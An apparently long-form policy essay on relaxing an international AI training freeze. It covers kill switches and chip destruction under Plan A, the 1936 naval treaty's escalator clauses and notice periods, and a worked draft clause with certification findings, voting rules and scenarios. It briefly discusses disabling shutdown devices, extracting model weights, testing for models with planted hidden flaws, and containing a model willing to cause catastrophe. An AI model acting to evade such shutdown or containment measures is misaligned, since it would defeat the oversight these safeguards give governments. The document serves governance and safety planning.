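Plan A includes a remedy designed to address this problem. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists making progress reversible as one of the plan's four principles. If the deal breaks down, the two governments destroy the chips built since the deal began, and the world returns to roughly the amount of compute it had at the start.

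Each government would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. In case someone sabotages these devices, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy the chips before letting that happen. He calls the arrangement a fail-safe, and says the plan could work without it at greater risk. He argues that two frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that a prepared way to destroy them is less likely to start a world war.

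Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach in time, destroy the chips in time, or choose to destroy them at all. A takeoff might finish within days, and a state planning one would first try to disable the shutdown devices and copy its best models to a safe place. The most serious doubt is whether governments would choose to destroy the chips. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because the government would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s could make up most of the physical economy.

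China would have a further reason to hold back. In Plan A's projection for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. Each country also keeps a reserve of chips that its rival can't destroy, roughly in proportion to their shares before the deal, 8% for China and 80% for the United States. Destroying everything else would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines the opposite case, in which China destroys everyone's chips because its economy depends on them less. Nobody can say now which calculation a Chinese leader would make in 2040, and that uncertainty weakens the deterrent.

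The host countries are another difficulty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states that would bargain for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Mowshowitz thinks this part of the problem is not especially hard if the economics work.

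Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies with nobody able to stop it. As a milder response, a government that suspected a breach could withhold the "continue" messages for a few weeks while inspectors investigated, and resume them if it was wrong. A government is more likely to do this because it would do far less damage than destruction. It would have to withhold the messages before any vote, since at Davidson's rate a takeoff in 2033 would be over in half the time that Resolution 2231 gave the Security Council.

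Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Governments would have fewer chips and factories to destroy, and could add chips later if this went badly. A plan that starts by adding chips is hard to reverse, because people will resist scrapping them. One serious drawback of the software path is that better methods spread to secret projects more easily than data centres do. Another is that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in a form people can't read. Davidson is unsure which path is safer, but leans towards starting with software because it is easier to abandon.

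### When an outsider breaks the limit: the 1936 naval treaty

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, and on 15 January 1936 it walked out of the conference that was negotiating a replacement. Britain, the United States and France went ahead without it, and that March they signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Second London Naval Treaty. It was to run until the end of 1942 and limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000 tons. Because the treaty did not bind Japan, which had the strongest navy in the Pacific after their own, the three countries included clauses for loosening the limits, which historians call escalator clauses.

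Under the clause on guns, the limit would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, according to a list of court exhibits on Cultural Japan, and the limit rose.

The delay hurt Britain, which wanted new battleships quickly and had to choose their guns before the date. It built the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* with 14-inch guns, according to the Navy General Board website. American designers had prepared for either outcome, and gave their next battleships 16-inch guns once the limit changed. A party that expects an escalator clause to take effect can likewise prepare for the looser limit without exceeding the current one.

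The clause on tonnage required more steps. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, any party could notify the others, stating exactly how far it wanted to depart from the limits and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notification, every party could depart from the limits as far as its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise.

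In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for its building plans, and Japan refused to reveal them. The three governments gave notice at the end of March and on 30 June agreed, without knowing what Japan was building, to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The new limit was far too low to match the *Yamato*, but it kept the three parties from racing each other until war broke out in 1939.

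An AI agreement could copy the sequence of notice, reasons, consultation and a minimum departure. It could also treat secrecy as evidence, as the three governments did in 1938. For example, if satellite images showed a large new data centre in a non-party state and that state refused inspectors for 60 days, the parties could assume it was training above the cap.

The remedy carries over less well to AI, because a larger battleship did not endanger the country that built it, while a party that answered a dangerous foreign AI by training its own would create a second danger. The parties should therefore try pressure first, such as cutting off chip supplies or imposing sanctions, and raise the cap only as far as needed to keep up. Near superintelligence, they should not raise it at all, since matching the outsider would not protect them if neither side could control what it had built.

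If the agreement doesn't say what the parties may do when an outside country has a realistic chance of overtaking them, they can't rely on general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks this situation would likely count as one. But the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and everyone negotiating an AI agreement already foresees this one.

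### How much notice a state should give

If a treaty lets a party withdraw because an outsider is catching up, it has to say how long the party must wait after giving notice. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which a non-party has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the cap before the non-party can overtake them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four, so Finke uses the shorter figure.

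The record matches xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which xAI fitted out in 122 days in 2024 inside a former appliance factory. An outsider without an empty factory and a large power supply would need longer. For the very large data centres that companies are building now, 12 months is therefore a better estimate of how fast an outsider could build, and four months is a cautious one.

The parties may not notice the construction immediately, however. If they take two months to notice and then give four months' notice, they are free in month six. An outsider building at the record pace starts training in month four, and one building at the planned gigawatt pace starts in month 12. The fast outsider's two-month head start is probably survivable, since the parties already have far more chips. If the parties took six months to notice, that head start would grow to six months.

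Finke's figure also depends on the size of the cap, which Finke assumes to be roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to planning and construction. The estimate covers a company's whole stock of chips, not a single run, but it suggests that an outsider could reach a low cap much sooner than a high one. At MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could use a thousand chips as fast as the H100, which would fit in an existing ordinary data centre. They could finish a run in about 12 days at full speed, or about five weeks at a third of that speed. No practical notice period is that short, so at a low cap the parties would have to rely on controlling chips.

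A notice period also protects the remaining parties from the state that is leaving. Unlike a country outside the agreement, a departing power such as the United States or China already has its data centres, and could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice ended. The remaining parties would want as much warning as possible, but four months is short by treaty standards, and Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

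The 1936 treaty avoided this conflict by letting parties exceed the limits after three months but still requiring them, as members, to tell each other what they were building. An AI agreement could likewise allow a limited increase in the cap four months after a party reported an outsider's progress, and require a year's notice from any state that wanted to leave. Inspectors would keep their access to that state's data centres during the year.

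## A worked example: drafting one trigger

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have frozen all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Their treaty has inspectors and a Council of member governments. The next phase would allow a single monitored run of ten times that size. Two published drafts would allow such an exception. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may authorise larger runs unless a Council member vetoes them. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds vote of its council to authorise them. Both limit the exception to activities that the head of the agency considers safe, and neither specifies what an applicant must show.

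The clause below fills that gap. It is an illustration, and negotiators would probably change many of its numbers.

### The clause

> 1. *Condition.* Once the freeze has lasted 18 months, the Council may permit one training run of up to 10^25 FLOP, including the computing used to generate its training data and any later training of the model. The United States and China jointly guard the site, which has at most 4,000 chips as fast as the H100 and no connection to outside networks.
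>
> 2. *Evidence.* A party may sponsor an application once the freeze has lasted six months. The developer files its training code, a safety case and written predictions of the model's abilities. The run needs all five of these findings:
>    - (a) Inspectors monitor at least 98% of each party's declared AI chips.
>    - (b) In three successive runs below the limit, each larger than the last, the developer correctly predicted how well its safety methods would work.
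>    - (c) The developer's largest permitted model passed tests for hidden flaws that miss at most one in forty models with deliberately planted flaws.
>    - (d) Expert attackers who knew the site's design could not extract a model's weights from it in 30 days.
>    - (e) The safeguards would contain the new model even if it were able and willing to cause a catastrophe.
>
>    Each developer may apply twice. It must wait six months after a failed application, and the second tests must use new questions. A withdrawn application counts as failed. Changes to this article do not affect an application already under way.
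>
> 3. *Certifiers.* Three teams test separately and report on the same day, six months after the application. One is from CAISI for the United States, one from an institute that China names when it signs, and one from a third-country institute that both governments choose when they sign. A finding stands if two teams confirm it. A team that cannot decide has not confirmed it.
>
> 4. *Decider.* The Council votes within 60 days of the reports. It permits the run if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour and neither the United States nor China votes against. Absent members count as abstaining. A government that votes against must name the finding it disputes. The teams re-examine that finding within 60 days, and the Council votes again.
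>
> 5. *Default.* If all three teams confirm every finding and the Council holds no vote within six months of the reports, the run may begin. In all other cases the freeze continues.
>
> 6. *Pause and reversal.* The run stops for up to 14 days of tests at 2, 4, 6 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and resumes only if two teams agree in writing. Any team may stop it at other times for 30 days, and two teams may extend the stop. No government may overrule them. After the run, the weights stay at the site and the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP. If two teams find the model dangerous, the inspectors destroy every copy.
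>
> 7. *Notice.* The sponsor gives all parties 30 days' notice of the start. A party leaving the treaty gives 12 months' notice and may not sponsor a run during that time. If two teams confirm that a non-party is preparing a run above 10^24 FLOP, any party may give four months' notice and then train a model of the same size, up to 10^25 FLOP. That run needs only findings (d) and (e), with no Council vote, but the site rules and paragraph 6 still apply.

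Most of these choices respond to something that went wrong, or right, elsewhere.

| Choice | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| Start with one run | The 1% first stage for chemical weapons tested the destruction plants at almost no military cost. |
| Count all contributing computation | Textile importers met their targets by counting goods they had never restricted. |
| Require a date and findings | Transition Day in the Iran deal arrived on its date without the inspectors' conclusion. |
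| List every finding at the start | Whaling governments waited years for the science, then faced a condition on supervision that the ban had not mentioned. |
| Protect pending applications from rule changes | Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing the model it applied to. |
| Let outside teams do the testing | Greece compiled its own deficit figures, and Eurostat could not audit them. |
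| Make opponents name a finding | Washington kept the embargo on Iraq for reasons that were not in the disarmament terms. |
| State what silence leads to | Members of the seabed authority disputed what a missed deadline obliged them to do. |
| Otherwise keep the freeze | New START ended without either government having to act. |
| Keep the weights on site | Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran but could not undo its nuclear progress. |
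| Give notice before matching an outsider | The 1936 naval treaty let parties exceed its limits only after notice, reasons and consultation. |

As in the usual process for a safety case, described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it. The clause uses three reviewers because neither government would trust the other's reviewer.

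The run needs all five findings because they concern different things. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) notes that a rule such as "pass four of five" suits several imperfect tests of one quality, while separate mandatory requirements each need their own check. Under a four-of-five rule, good predictions could make up for a leaking site. Requiring all five makes more safe projects fail. If a safe project satisfied each finding 95% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all five only 77% of the time. A second application would raise its overall chance of passing to about 95%.

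Further applications would mostly help unsafe projects. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates a developer that tests 100 harmful models and releases any that passes. The developer released at least one in 97.5% of trials when each model faced the ordinary pass mark, and in 3.0% when the pass mark was made stricter to allow for the number of models. The clause likewise divides an error allowance of one in twenty between two applications, leaving one in forty for each. The teams would need a lot of testing to meet this standard, since showing that their tests miss at most one flawed model in forty would mean catching about 120 out of 120.

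Letting the run start if no one responds is tolerable only because the run would be modest by current standards. Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. If the freeze began in January 2027, the run could start in July 2028. With algorithms improving threefold a year, 10^25 FLOP would then be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^26 in mid-2025, less than the 4.6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok-3, the largest model on its list.

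### From application to decision

This is the fastest timetable the clause allows.

| Months into the freeze | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 | The developer applies. Inspectors have 30 days to check the file. |
| 7 | Three teams of ten start work. A separate group begins planting flaws in 120 small models. |
| 8 | The teams test those models, mixed with 120 sound ones, without knowing which are which. |
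| 9 | The teams test the developer's largest permitted model and check its three earlier predictions. |
| 10 | Attackers spend 30 days trying to get weights out of the site. |
| 11 | The developer has 14 days to correct factual errors. The teams do not see one another's drafts. |
| 12 | All three teams publish their reports on the same day. |
| 13 | Council members question the teams. |
| 14 | The Council votes, at most 60 days after the reports. |

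If a government disputes a finding, the second vote comes in month 16. The run can't start before month 18, so nobody gains by hurrying the teams. A government that avoids a vote after unanimous reports gains nothing, because the run may start in month 18 anyway. The run takes about 87 days on 4,000 chips at a third of full speed, and four 14-day stops bring the total to about five months.

A longer minimum would give the developer more time to test its predictions, but the freeze may become harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind it. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the rival could catch up in 12 months at the start but in less than six by month 24. Each country then needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit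 of cooperating after month 18.9. The example uses assumed payoffs and concerns a pause at the frontier, so it is only a rough guide to this freeze.

On that timetable, a developer that failed once would get its second vote in about month 26. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also do verified safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Halving the cost of monitoring would therefore do more than the safety research to make a second application possible.

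### Four situations

Suppose the evidence is ambiguous, and the American and third-country teams confirm finding (e) but the Chinese team does not. The finding stands, but because the reports are not unanimous, the run needs a vote, and China can block the run. In the episode of Plan A's story quoted in the blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a dispute like this went to the two presidents. Here, the freeze continues unless the Council approves the run.

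The weak point is the third-country team, which both governments would pressure heavily because it would usually cast the deciding vote. If each team independently confirmed a safe project 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, at least two of the three would confirm 97% of safe projects and 22% of dangerous ones. Requiring all three to confirm would cut the share of dangerous projects confirmed to 3%, but it would also reject 27% of safe projects.

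Nervous teams may also prefer to write that they found no evidence of danger. In one of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a rule to release a model unless testers detected harm let a harmful one through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required positive evidence that the model was within its limits. This is why a finding doesn't count as confirmed if the team can't decide, and why finding (c) requires tests of known strength as well as a clean result.

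Suppose all three teams confirm every finding, but China votes against because the United States has delayed chip sales. China must name a finding and would probably choose (e), which depends most on judgement. The teams re-examine (e) and confirm it again, China votes against a second time, and the freeze continues. The clause exposes the pretext but doesn't remove the veto, so a government that doesn't mind the embarrassment can block every application.

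The drafters could let the run go ahead after a second unanimous report unless two-thirds of the Council objected. But then each power would have to accept that the other might train a larger model against its wishes, and either might refuse to sign.

The rule limits repeated attempts by allowing each developer two applications, six months apart, with new questions the second time. Unlimited private rehearsal does little harm as long as the official questions are new. The rule fails if cooperating companies also apply. Five companies would have ten attempts between them, and if an unsafe project has a one in forty chance of passing each time, it has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes the general problem, in which checks at a fixed confidence level accumulate risk over a long series of versions.

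Limiting each country to two applications would close this gap and bring the risk back to about 5% per country. However, a careless company could use up its country's chances, so governments would have to choose between applicants, and the best-connected company might be chosen.

Finally, suppose a country outside the treaty begins to prepare a run of 10^25 FLOP. It need not be a superpower. Epoch AI estimates that the Saudi oil company Aramco had trained a model at about that scale by mid-2025. Any party may give notice and match the outsider's run four months later, at a guarded site. Four months is probably soon enough if the outsider has to build a data centre. But if it already has 10,000 chips in a working one, it could finish in about five weeks, well before the notice period ends.

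Shortening the notice to one month would leave the teams barely enough time for the 30-day attack on the site. It would also let a government that was tired of the freeze leave within weeks by citing a poorly supported report about an outsider.

### A looser and a stricter version

Readers who disagree about the danger can still agree on much of the clause, including the single run, the guarded site, the limit on applications and the stops during training. The table changes only the parts they are likely to dispute.

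| Part | Looser | As drafted | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | Month 14 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
| Findings | (a), (c) and (d) | All five | All five, plus agreement among independent experts that the next size is safe |
| Teams that must confirm | Two of three | Two of three | All three |
| No vote after favourable reports | Run may begin after 60 days | Run may begin after six months if the reports are unanimous | Freeze continues |
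| An outsider nears the limit | Match it after one month | Match it after four months | Sanctions and chip controls only |

The dispute is partly about whether algorithms will keep improving at the trend rate above. If they do, the new model would use less effective computation than Grok-3 did, and the looser version risks little. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would raise the run's effective scale to about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Grok-3's. Because the looser version drops the findings on predictions and on a hostile model, the teams might not discover such a jump until the first stop.

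The problem with the stricter version is that Month 36 is later than any of the dates in Gan's example, so the parties would probably also have to stop the world's stock of AI chips from growing. Even supporters of faster plans take a long halt seriously. A planner at the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". One commenter on the group's announcement put the chance of human extinction or loss of control at 98% if the major labs continue roughly as they have, and wanted a ban on all new models, so no version of this clause would satisfy them.

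### Ten questions for any plan

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality in a relaxation condition, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they are less worried, the questions below about checking, blocking and leaving matter more.

1. What exactly must be true before the phase changes, and could two rival governments each check it?
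2. Does the evidence concern the systems that the next phase would allow, or only today's?
3. What is the cheapest way to meet the condition without reducing the danger?
4. Who certifies the evidence, and who appoints and pays them?
5. How many times may an applicant try, and who counts the failures?
6. Who decides, and can one government block the decision for reasons outside the text?
7. What happens if nobody decides, and who would prefer that?
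8. Who must take the first step that cannot be undone, and what do they hold in return?
9. If the next phase goes wrong, what can the parties get back, and how quickly?
10. If an outsider or a departing member breaks the limit, would the parties notice in time, and what may they do?
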